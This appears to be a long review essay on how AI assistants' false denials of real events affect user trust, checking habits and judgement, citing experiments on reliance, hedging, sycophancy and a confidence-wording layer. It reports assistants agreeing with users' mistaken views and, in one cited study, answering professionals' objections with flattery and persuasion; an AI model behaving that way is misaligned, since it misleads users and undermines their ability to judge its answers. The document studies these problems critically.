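Another version of the betting game tested whether people learn to distrust a system on one subject only. The system made its confident mistakes either only on maths questions or only on trivia. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other, so people distinguished somewhat between the subjects, but much of their doubt spread from one to the other. Similarly, a user who catches a false denial about today's news might also start to doubt correct denials of old hoaxes.

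### How feedback changes trust

People can learn quite precisely which answers to believe when they get prompt feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge 50 answers from an AI system using only its stated confidence, and told them after each judgment whether the system was right. With an overconfident system, participants judged 55% of the first ten answers correctly and 87% of the last ten. The task was unusually easy, because someone who knew how the system's confidence related to its accuracy could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

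Another group used a system that was usually wrong when it sounded sure and right when it sounded unsure. In this group, 44% failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. This may help explain why an always-wrong adviser kept some influence even when people received feedback. When a question has only two answers, such an adviser is as useful as one that is always right, but the user has to do the opposite of what it recommends.

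Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a standard rule from psychology. In simplified form, it is

new trust = old trust + learning rate × (outcome − expectation)

The outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the expectation is the probability the person assigned to its being right. Suppose a user is 90% sure that a denial is correct. If she learns that it was false, the difference is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and her trust falls sharply. If she learns that it was correct, the difference is only +0.1. If she never finds out, there is no outcome to put into the formula, so her trust doesn't change.

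If she believes a false denial, she might also count it as a correct answer, which would raise her trust slightly. The students without feedback showed no general rise in persuasion across conversations, so there is little evidence of this, at least within a single session. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, but they didn't test this.

### Denials that nobody corrects

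*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) points out that people who can't verify a system's answers must judge it by what they can observe, such as its performance and how it communicates. A traveller who never learns that a restaurant was real is in the same position as the students who never saw the right answers.

The false denials that people discover are also a misleading sample. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant gives a user 100 denials in a year and 10 are false, 4 about major news and 6 about obscure books and products. She soon discovers the 4 errors about news from other sources, but never discovers the other 6. If she assumes the remaining 96 denials are correct, she will believe that the assistant is right 96% of the time instead of 90%. She will also conclude that it makes mistakes only about news, and will trust it fully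 on the obscure subjects where she most needs to be careful.

Even when users find out the truth, it may be too late for them to learn much about when to trust the assistant. The students saw the right answer within moments, but a reader who asked ChatGPT about Maduro in the morning might see the evening news without thinking back to its answer. Nobody seems to have followed users for months to find out what they learn when feedback is this delayed.

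Experience could even make false denials more convincing. Fabrications are easier to catch, so a user may conclude that the assistant invents things but rarely overlooks real ones. The user would then be especially inclined to believe the assistant when it says something doesn't exist. No experiment has tested this, but it would follow if people learn mainly from the errors they discover.

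## Do people check less and lose judgement when they rely on assistants?

Users learn only from the false denials they discover, and they will discover few if they stop checking. The worry that AI assistants make people careless combines several claims: that people stop searching once they have an AI answer, that they adopt wrong answers without examining them, and, most seriously, that they become worse at judging things for themselves. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a historian who takes an assistant's word for an archive's opening hours has stopped searching, but she hasn't become worse at her work. The evidence comes from studies of AI answers in general, not of false denials.

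### Do people stop searching?

For many Google searches, an AI-written summary appears above the usual list of links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyses the browsing of 900 US adults who let the polling organisation track it in March 2025. Of their 68,879 searches, 18% produced a summary. The table gives shares of visits to each kind of results page:

| What the person did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
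|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

This fits the claim that AI answers end searches but doesn't establish it, because the two groups of searches differed from the start. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types "BBC" wants to visit a website and will click through whether or not Google shows a summary, but a person asking how many grams there are in an ounce can stop once they see the number, whether it comes from an AI summary or a website.

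Search Engine Roundtable, a trade publication, reports that Google's executives don't accept studies of this kind, but that Google won't release its own click data. The figures are also old. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Google has since overhauled its search page and replaced links with AI summaries, so people probably click even less now.

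Clicks are also a poor measure of checking. A person who reads a summary and then types a newspaper's address into her browser may have checked the summary, but Pew's categories count her as having left Google. A person who clicks on a shop's page to buy a camera has clicked without checking anything.

Interviews give more detail about checking, although they rely on self-reports. In *To cheat or not to cheat?*, a study of undergraduates, one student caught every error in a set of worked problems, and another went back to the textbook. A third found that only the first of the AI's references was real. A fourth would keep trusting the system even after it contradicted itself, "because by now I rely on it more and more", although that dependence is a reason to check its answers.

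Other users check by challenging the assistant itself, as some participants in Liu and colleagues' study did. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study of professionals at Boston Consulting Group who tried to expose mistakes in AI output. The more they objected, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery.

### Why a denial may end a search sooner

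A user who is told that a camera exists may look up its price or a review and might then discover a mistake, but one who is told that it doesn't exist is unlikely to look any further.

A simple calculation shows when she should keep looking anyway. Let q be the probability that the camera exists after the denial, V the value of finding it and C the cost of searching. If a search would certainly find a real camera, it is worth doing when

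q × V > C

Suppose finding the camera is worth an hour of her time and the search takes ten minutes. She should continue if q is more than one sixth, or about 17%. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a user who started with no idea was left with a 5% chance after a denial about an old, well-documented subject, and a 40% chance after a denial about a recent one. So she should stop if the camera is supposedly a famous one from the 1960s, but keep looking if it supposedly went on sale last month. If she doesn't know that the assistant may lack recent data, she will probably stop in both cases.

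Search results may include sources that disagree, which gives the reader a reason to pause. An assistant removes that reason by giving a single, decisive answer, as Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) point out in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

A denial could instead prompt someone who is already sure to keep looking. The users who answered ChatGPT's denial of the attack on Caracas with screenshots had clearly done so. The idea that denials end searches sooner is an inference, and Pew's data can't test it because they don't separate denials from other summaries. A proper test would randomly show people confirmations or denials and record what they did next.

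### Following wrong answers

Some people adopt an AI answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as a sum, but keeps control of the reasoning. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small online group that repeated the first experiment.

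Participants answered seven questions that each tempt people into a particular mistake. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

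Accuracy is a better measure of the assistant's influence than the 80% figure, which overstates it because many people would have made the same mistake without the assistant. People who worked alone got 46% of the questions right. Those with the assistant got 71% right when it was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. These averages include questions on which people never consulted it. If having the assistant available didn't affect accuracy on those questions, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the questions where people did consult it (the overall drop of 14.3 points divided by 0.53, the share of questions on which they consulted it).

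The results also don't show how carefully people examined the answers. Someone who is convinced by a wrong explanation after thinking hard about it gives the same answer as someone who copies it without thinking, and Shaw and Nave count both as surrender. So there is strong evidence that people adopted the wrong answers, but weaker evidence that they did so without scrutiny.

People who had the assistant rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone. Part of this 12-point difference was justified, because people with the assistant got about 51% of the questions right, 5 points more than those without it, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time. But the difference in confidence was larger than the difference in accuracy, and confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

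The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. They did worse overall, but when they consulted the assistant, they followed its wrong answers about as often (72%) as people with unlimited time did (75%). In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. The higher scorers were probably better at the puzzles, which could explain the difference even if they were no more suspicious of the assistant.

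### Paying people to be right

In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group got neither:

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong AI answers rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
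| Accuracy when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People in the paid group also followed more of the right answers, so they didn't simply become more suspicious. On the d′ scale, which measures how well people distinguish good advice from bad, these rates correspond to a rise from about 0.3 to 1.2.

The comparison with working alone gives no sign that payment and feedback made wrong advice less damaging. Without payment and feedback, people were about 12 points less accurate with a wrong assistant than on their own, and with payment and feedback the gap was about 19 points. This increase could easily be due to chance, since each person answered only one question without the assistant. Payment and feedback seem to have made people better at the puzzles with or without help.

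The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. At work, people often have neither. Axios cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers didn't validate AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Someone who has heard only a rumour of an event should usually say she doesn't know whether it happened. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice makes people less willing to say they don't know. The experiments used six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film Momo, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong.

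In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. The second experiment used wrong answers that the model had produced earlier, so that the model always responded. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The next three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining:

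| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the last experiment, the AI answer appeared automatically, as a search summary does, and the result was much the same.

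The fall in right answers is more worrying than the fall in "I don't know" because it means some people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than only accepting bad advice where they didn't know the answer. Under the payment rule in the last experiment, people without AI lost an average of about 4 cents over the six questions, while those with AI lost about 39 cents.

Money helped a little, raising accuracy with AI by 5 to 7 points. It also led people to ask the model slightly less often when they had the choice. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no reliable evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

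Participants in the third experiment also rated their confidence. Where no money was at stake, the ratings averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. People gave a rating even when they had declined to answer, which must have lowered the average without AI, but not by much. If everyone who declined had given a rating of zero, those who answered would still have averaged only about 36.

The Next Web reports these confidence ratings alongside the fall in declined answers from 44% to 3% and a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9%. The three comparisons come from different sets of participants, so they don't describe changes in any one group. They also don't show how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose a model that would fail. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, although all three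 failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives.

A flat denial might have a similar effect on someone who has heard a rumour. She may treat the question as settled if an assistant says "It didn't happen", whereas "I don't know whether it happened" would give her a reason to watch the news. This is an extrapolation from findings about turtles and hairstyles, and people may be more careful about a war.

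### Is it rational not to check?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. The payment rule made answering worthwhile for anyone who thought the AI's answer was more than 50% likely to be right, and most people's experience of assistants would suggest that it was. Someone who has heard an answer from a source she has reason to think reliable may no longer be able to say "I don't know" honestly. The experiments show how much damage unreliable advice can do, but they don't show that people were foolish to take it.

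Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where they work, also says that deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. But *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of work on problematic AI use, points out that some studies describe ordinary reliance on AI as dependency.

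The puzzle experiment gives an idea of when relying on an assistant pays. Compared with working alone, people gained 25 points when the assistant was right and lost 14 when it was wrong. If they behaved the same way whatever its overall accuracy, access to it would help on average as long as it was right more than 36% of the time:

14.3 / (25.2 + 14.3) = 0.36

Relying on the assistant too little also lowered scores. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would produce an average score of 67% (0.9 × 71.0 + 0.1 × 31.5), while someone who always followed it would score 90%. Most current assistants would do far better than 90% on these puzzles, so people who solved them alone would mostly make extra mistakes.

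This argument works for an assistant whose errors are spread randomly across subjects. But false denials probably cluster on recent and obscure subjects, so a user does better to reserve her checking for those. Even then she can't check everything, and Axios notes that double-checking can use up the time the tool saved.

### Judging news after the help ends

A person who often defers to an assistant might eventually come to need it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this at the MIT Media Lab with real and AI-generated news items, each pairing a headline with a picture. Of the 105 people they recruited, 67 completed all three sessions, two weeks apart, and passed the attention checks.

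In each session, participants first judged four items alone. They then judged the same items again after discussing them with an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone.

While the assistant was available, it raised accuracy by 21 points on average. People who started with a wrong judgement changed it in 81% of conversations. But people didn't seem to learn anything from the assistant that they could use later. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

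MIT News quotes a press summary that describes this as a 15% decline in people's ability to detect fake news. The MIT Media Lab is more careful in its own account, saying that people did worse immediately after using AI. At the start of the last session, after two weeks without the assistant, participants' accuracy was only 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first session, a difference that could be due to chance.

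Rani and colleagues conclude that people partly recovered between sessions, and that the larger decline came at least in part from short-term dependency or tiredness after using the assistant. This is plausible, but given the margins of error, the 8.5-point gap between the two declines could also be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller decline runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so the study is compatible with a large lasting loss or with none.

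The decline came almost entirely from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points from each session to the next. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. People hadn't just become readier to call everything real, since that would also have raised their accuracy on real items, unless it was already nearly perfect. The result for real items is more relevant to false denials, because a person who reads that a real event didn't happen needs to recognise true news. There was no clear sign that participants had become worse at that.

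The share of participants' messages that agreed with the assistant also rose, from 21% to 28.5%. The paper treats this as a sign of growing reliance. It may be, but it doesn't necessarily show over-reliance. The researchers had already removed the six items that the assistant got wrong, so participants had good reason to agree with it more as they used it.

The paper also sorts participants into five groups, such as "growing skeptics" and "dependency developers", according to how they described their experience. These labels are weak evidence because one participant, who said "I was fairly passive in this process", appears as an example of both groups.

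### A lower score or a lost ability?

People may do worse without a tool because they have lost a skill, but they may also be tired, bored or facing harder questions. To isolate the effect of using AI, researchers need a second group that does the same tasks without it:

effect of AI use = (later score − earlier score, with AI) − (later score − earlier score, without AI)

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such group, so they could measure only the first bracket. People who never used the assistant might also have lost, say, 5 points, perhaps because the later items were harder or because they had stopped trying. The effect of AI use would then be about 10 points instead of 15 for judgements at the end of a session, and about 2 instead of 7 for those at the start.

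Even a comparison group wouldn't show whether people had lost a skill or were making less effort. In the puzzle experiments, payment and feedback raised people's unaided accuracy from 42% to 64%, although nobody taught them how to solve the puzzles. A drop of 15 points could therefore occur among people who still have the skill but are trying less hard. Paying both groups for accuracy in the final test could show which explanation is right. If the people who had used AI caught up, they hadn't lost the skill.

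Stronger evidence of lost skill may come from people who practise the same task for years. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that linked doctors' regular use of AI during colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel) to worse performance when they worked without it. The doctors were experts doing their normal work at several medical centres, so the finding doesn't rest on an artificial laboratory task. But the study was observational, so something else, such as a heavier workload, could have changed at the same time.

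For students, the question is often whether they acquire a skill at all. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained, and that the pattern varied with age and supervision. According to the paper, calculators saved time without a similar decline because students still had to do the reasoning. It attributes the difference to cognitive surrender. But a student who copies an answer to finish his homework sooner could learn less without trusting the AI much.

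A student who never learns a method is no better at spotting a wrong answer than someone who learned it and then lost it. Capraro told The Next Web that he is particularly concerned about children, who encounter these systems before they have developed critical thinking. Adults who grew up with newspapers and search engines already know how to look up an event. They are more likely to lose the habit than the ability, and a habit is probably easier to recover.

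Letting a skill weaken can also be worthwhile. *Generative AI, Cognitive Offloading, and Learner Agency in Higher Education*, a review of research on students, notes that handing work to AI can free up effort for harder thinking. Few people regret losing their speed at long division, because a calculator is nearly always available and correct.

A user who has stopped comparing an assistant's answers with other sources may never notice the lapse, because false denials look just like correct ones. It is harder to notice than forgetting how to do long division, which a user discovers as soon as her calculator's battery runs out.

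## What reduces the harm of false denials?

People who have stopped checking an assistant's answers depend on it to show them when one might be wrong. Developers control how it words a denial, whether it searches first and how it responds when a user objects. Users can also protect themselves to some extent, though researchers have mostly tested ways to do this on wrong AI answers in general rather than false denials specifically.

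### Three answers to one question

Suppose someone asks on the evening of 3 January 2026 why the United States invaded Venezuela and captured its president. An assistant whose training data end in September 2024 could respond in any of these ways:

- It could deny the event: "The United States has not invaded Venezuela, and Nicolás Maduro has not been captured." This sentence comes from ChatGPT's real answer, as quoted by CJR.
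- It could state what it lacks and why: "I can't tell whether this happened. My training data end in September 2024, and I haven't searched the web. A news site will have current reports."
- It could search and then answer: "President Trump announced today that US forces had captured Maduro and flown him out of the country. These reports are from the past few hours", followed by links.

An assistant that says its data doesn't cover a recent event should leave the user's belief about that event unchanged, provided it says the same about real and invented events. It also helps if the assistant explains why it doesn't know. Some users suspected a cover-up when Meta AI wouldn't discuss the July 2024 shooting, and some of ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts made people more likely to believe false headlines. A cutoff date is an ordinary reason for not knowing, and a user who is given one can look for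 newer sources.

But this answer is unhelpful if the user is asking about a hoax. Someone who has read that Canada invaded Greenland this morning would be better off with a flat denial. A search can handle both cases, because it would find many reports of the raid on Caracas and none of an invasion of Greenland.

A search may also find nothing about a real event that is ten minutes old, or about a novel that sold 200 copies. The assistant should then describe the search: "I searched news sites at 2.15 pm and found no reports of this." A user who knows the event happened at 2.05 can see why the result is weak evidence.

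### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists several ways to reduce the impact of an assistant's errors, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025). ChatGPT did neither when it denied Maduro's capture about two months later.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the document clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". An unsupported premise can still be true. For example, Maduro had been captured, though ChatGPT had no support for that premise.

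Anthropic also trains its Claude models on written principles, which it calls a constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes the company's aim of giving Claude traits such as "curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness". Open-mindedness would help a model respond to news it has no record of, but it is too general to determine whether the model should search, abstain or say the news is probably false.

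Published rules describe how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a formal framework for model behaviour, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe it as a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. They also introduce tests of how well models follow the Spec. Such tests would be more useful for reducing false denials if they included true but surprising events from after the training cutoff, since a test with only false premises would reward a model for rejecting everything.

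Developers also adjust their products to suit users' preferences, which can make answers more or less careful. In its March 2026 release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI promised better use of web results and fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Less declarative phrasing should make false denials less persuasive, but removing caveats could make them more persuasive, because a caveat looks unnecessary whenever the answer turns out to be right. In January 2026, OpenAI also shortened the default thinking time of another model because users preferred faster responses. The preference for speed also discourages companies from running a search for every question.

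### A system that expresses doubt

A developer could also add software that decides how firmly the assistant words each answer. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built such a layer on top of an existing language model. It stores claims in a simple form, such as "Venezuela, president, Maduro", and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. It distinguishes four states:

| State | When it applies | What the layer does |
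|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | No candidate answer, or confidence below 0.15 | Declines to answer |
| Unsure | Confidence from 0.15 up to 0.75 | Usually hedges |
| Confident | Confidence of 0.75 or more | Usually states the answer plainly |
| Wrong and revising | It accepts a correction, or new information conflicts with a stored claim | Updates the claim, and admits the mistake if it accepted a user's correction |

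The layer estimates confidence in two ways and uses the lower result. The first is the average probability the model gave to the pieces of text in its answer. For the second, the layer asks the model the same question eight more times, with some randomness, and counts how often the new answers match the original answer.

The wording also depends on where a claim came from. The layer never plainly states a claim that it inferred or got from a user. It also gives no answer from the model's memory if confidence is below 0.40, a stricter rule than the 0.15 threshold. When Cochinescu switched off the 0.15 threshold, nothing in the main test changed.

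This design should prevent some false denials. If the model has no candidate answer to a question about a minor novelist, the layer declines to answer, whereas an unmodified model might say she never existed. The design would help less with Maduro, because a model highly confident in its outdated answer would still state it plainly.

When a user objects to a stored claim, the layer accepts the correction if its confidence in the claim is below 75%, or if a document collection it can search supports the correction. Otherwise it keeps the claim. So if the layer was 90% confident that Maduro was president, the user could not change the answer just by insisting, but a current news report in the collection could.

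The rule has two weaknesses. The layer accepts any correction on a subject it has no stored claim about. It also gives every accepted correction a confidence of 0.85, which is above the 0.75 threshold. If a user mistakenly gives it a false correction, the layer could therefore resist her attempt to take it back, unless the documents support her.

### What the evaluation found

Cochinescu tested the layer on a very small language model with questions about the capitals of 60 countries, of which the model knew 45. In 120 conversations, simulated users asked questions and offered true and false corrections. No people took part, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would trust the layer more.

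The layer reduced confident false answers to 1.8%, compared with 8.7% for a version that always answered plainly. It also answered fewer questions, 83.3% compared with 92.5%, but its answers were slightly more accurate.

But it failed four of the seven checks that Cochinescu had set in advance. One failure came partly from the scoring method, which assumed that plainly stated answers would be right 90% of the time. The version that never hedged happened to be right about that often, so it seemed very well calibrated. The layer's milder form of hedging was also excessive, since answers that carried it were right 97% of the time. A user who treated that wording as a real warning would reject many correct answers.

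The probability estimate was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. For one country, the model gave the former capital with an average probability of 0.94. When the layer relied on this estimate alone, it worded a right answer more firmly than a wrong one only 41% of the time (counting ties as half), below the 50% expected by chance. Using agreement between repeated answers instead raised this to 66%. Both differences from chance are uncertain because every conversation drew on the same 60 facts.

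If the agreement method does work better, it is more likely to catch guesses than outdated knowledge, because a model could repeat the same outdated answer all nine times.

### Accepting corrections without simply agreeing

An assistant that accepted every correction would never persist in a false denial, but it would also accept every hoax. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with users rather than tell the truth.

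Cochinescu's layer accepted 87.5% of true corrections and 42% of false ones. Most of the corrections it accepted were about subjects on which it had no stored claim, where it accepts everything. Among corrections that contradicted a stored claim, it accepted 44% of the true ones (12 of 27) and 15% of the false ones (19 of 131). This difference came from the documents, which covered 34 of the 60 countries and supported true corrections much more often than false ones.

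Whether this is better than accepting everything depends on how often users are right. If p is the share of corrections that are true, the layer makes fewer mistakes than an assistant that always gives in when

0.56p + 0.15(1 − p) < 1 − p

The left side counts the true corrections the layer rejects and the false ones it accepts. The condition holds when p is below about 0.61. If 90% of the people who object to a denial of today's news are right, the layer would make about 52 mistakes per 100 corrections, compared with 10 for an assistant that always agreed. This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that the rates from a quiz on capitals apply to news, which is doubtful. The example still shows that resisting corrections is harmful if the assistant can't look anything up.

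### How agreement can mislead a rational user

Sycophancy can also cause false denials. If a user asks "The raid on Caracas was a hoax, wasn't it?", the assistant may deny the raid because she seems to expect it to. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which models from seven families agreed with users' mistaken opinions 64% of the time on average.

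Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly logical user can become more confident in a mistaken belief if the assistant picks evidence to match her view. Suppose she is trying to find a rule for sequences of three numbers from 1 to 20. She thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers that go up by two" or "any even numbers". The second is correct. Only 8 sequences fit the first rule, while 1,000 fit the second if numbers can repeat.

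She suggests the narrow rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as an example. The chatbot picked the example to fit her suggestion, so it is no evidence for the rule. But if she assumes that the chatbot chose at random from all the sequences that fit the true rule, the example is 125 times as likely under the narrow rule, and her confidence in that rule should rise from 50% to 99%.

Batista and Griffiths show that, across many such users, the average belief doesn't move:

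E[P(h | d₀, d₁)] = P(h | d₀)

Here h is a possible rule, d₀ is the evidence a user started with, and d₁ is the chatbot's example. E is the average over users, each of whom suggests a rule with the probability they assign to it. In the example, the half who suggest the narrow rule become almost certain of it, and nearly all the others become certain of the broad one. Almost everyone becomes more confident, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

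The study tested the idea with 557 people and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Participants first saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw two more sequences and revised their guess each time. The true rule was that all three numbers were even.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
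| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version, which had instructions to praise people's thinking, led 11.8% to the rule.

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. Their confidence fell sharply, but this was mostly justified because about 70% of them still had the wrong rule.

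Why this happened is less clear. The difference between sequences that fitted people's guesses (8.4%) and sequences that contradicted them (14.1%) could be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot may have chosen tidy examples because it misunderstood the task, and Batista and Griffiths suggest that models may treat a request for help as a request for supporting examples. Dropout could also have affected the comparison, because 16% of people who saw random sequences left before the final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

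For a disputed news event, the equivalent of a random sequence is evidence that the assistant finds without considering what the user believes. A search provides this only if the query is neutral. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky in which people typed terms that reflected their own views, such as "caffeine health risks", and got results that matched those views. An assistant that searches for "Maduro capture hoax" may mostly find articles about fakes, while one that searches for "Maduro 3 January" would find the reports of the raid. With neutral queries, an assistant can change its answer when the user is right and keep it when she is wrong.

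### Hedges, explanations and sources

The most valuable aids for users lower their reliance on wrong answers without lowering it on right ones. Hedges don't automatically do this. In the trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, players relied on the AI assistant, Marvin, only 52% of the time even after it said "I'm pretty sure it's". Players couldn't see Marvin's answers, so a hedge would have lowered their reliance on right and wrong ones alike.

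A 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", can make people rely less on a model's answers. Lower reliance is useful only if the assistant hedges mainly when it is wrong.

Kim and colleagues reported more selective effects in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They first asked people to think aloud while using a language model, then ran an experiment on the features that had influenced them. Explanations made people rely more on answers, including wrong ones, though inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce over-reliance. Clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

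Citing sources may help less with denials, because websites rarely report that something didn't happen. An assistant that denied Maduro's capture could have linked to genuine articles from 2024 that called him president. Links would help more if the assistant showed the date of each article, since readers can see that an article from 2024 is no evidence about a raid in 2026. The phrase "as of late 2025" in Perplexity's answer was a similar clue for readers who noticed it.

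Zheng and colleagues also mention Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. This may do little harm when the source is good, but it could leave an outdated denial unchallenged.

### Clarifying questions

Assistants increasingly ask users about their needs before answering. This could help with false denials, because a user's reply to "When did this happen?" might show that the assistant needs to search. But such questions can also make people less careful with the assistant's answer.

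Zheng and colleagues asked 180 people to plan everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a pair of earbuds. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and adapted its recommendations to the answers.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
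| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions increased reliance on right and wrong answers by similar amounts. These averages give a d′ (a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) of about 0.56 without the questions and 0.66 with them, so people accepted more answers without becoming much better at choosing which to accept. With the questions, people also felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check, although their trust ratings hardly differed.

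People who had answered questions were more likely to accept an error on a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than an error on another topic (43%). An assistant that asks which Venezuelan president the user means, and then denies that anyone captured him, might likewise seem to have looked into the matter. The experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the adapted recommendations, and none of its errors was a denial.

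The same experiment suggests that vague suspicion does little to stop people from accepting errors. Afterwards, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed the error had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected something was wrong had accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). These answers rely on memory, but they give reason to doubt that a general notice such as "AI can make mistakes" would protect many people. A notice that the assistant had not searched for news since September 2024 would identify the specific problem.

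### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

People can also learn to recognise how false claims persuade. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims and grouped their persuasion methods into 13 types, such as appeals to authority or fear. They then tested a short course on these methods with 749 US adults. The full version included a reminder that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false.

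Participants rated true claims and false ones written by AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The main measure was the difference between the two average ratings. The full course increased this difference by 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. For unfamiliar claims, the increase was 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80).

Average belief in false claims was about 0.23 points lower with the course than without it, while belief in true claims was almost the same. The evidence is modest, because the result for false claims was exploratory and fewer people finished the course than the shorter versions (85% against 92%).

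The course probably helps less with false denials. "That didn't happen" contains no appeal to fear or hint of conspiracy, so trained readers have little to recognise. They need to know that the assistant may have no current information, which the course didn't teach. A short lesson on knowledge cutoffs would be easy to test.

Guo and colleagues also gave the course to language models, which played the part of US adults and rated claims about events after their training data ended. When Gemini 2.5 Flash learned about persuasion methods without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its rating of false claims didn't fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false ones lower. Instructions that only encourage a model to look for manipulation could therefore make false denials more common.

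### Who is responsible?

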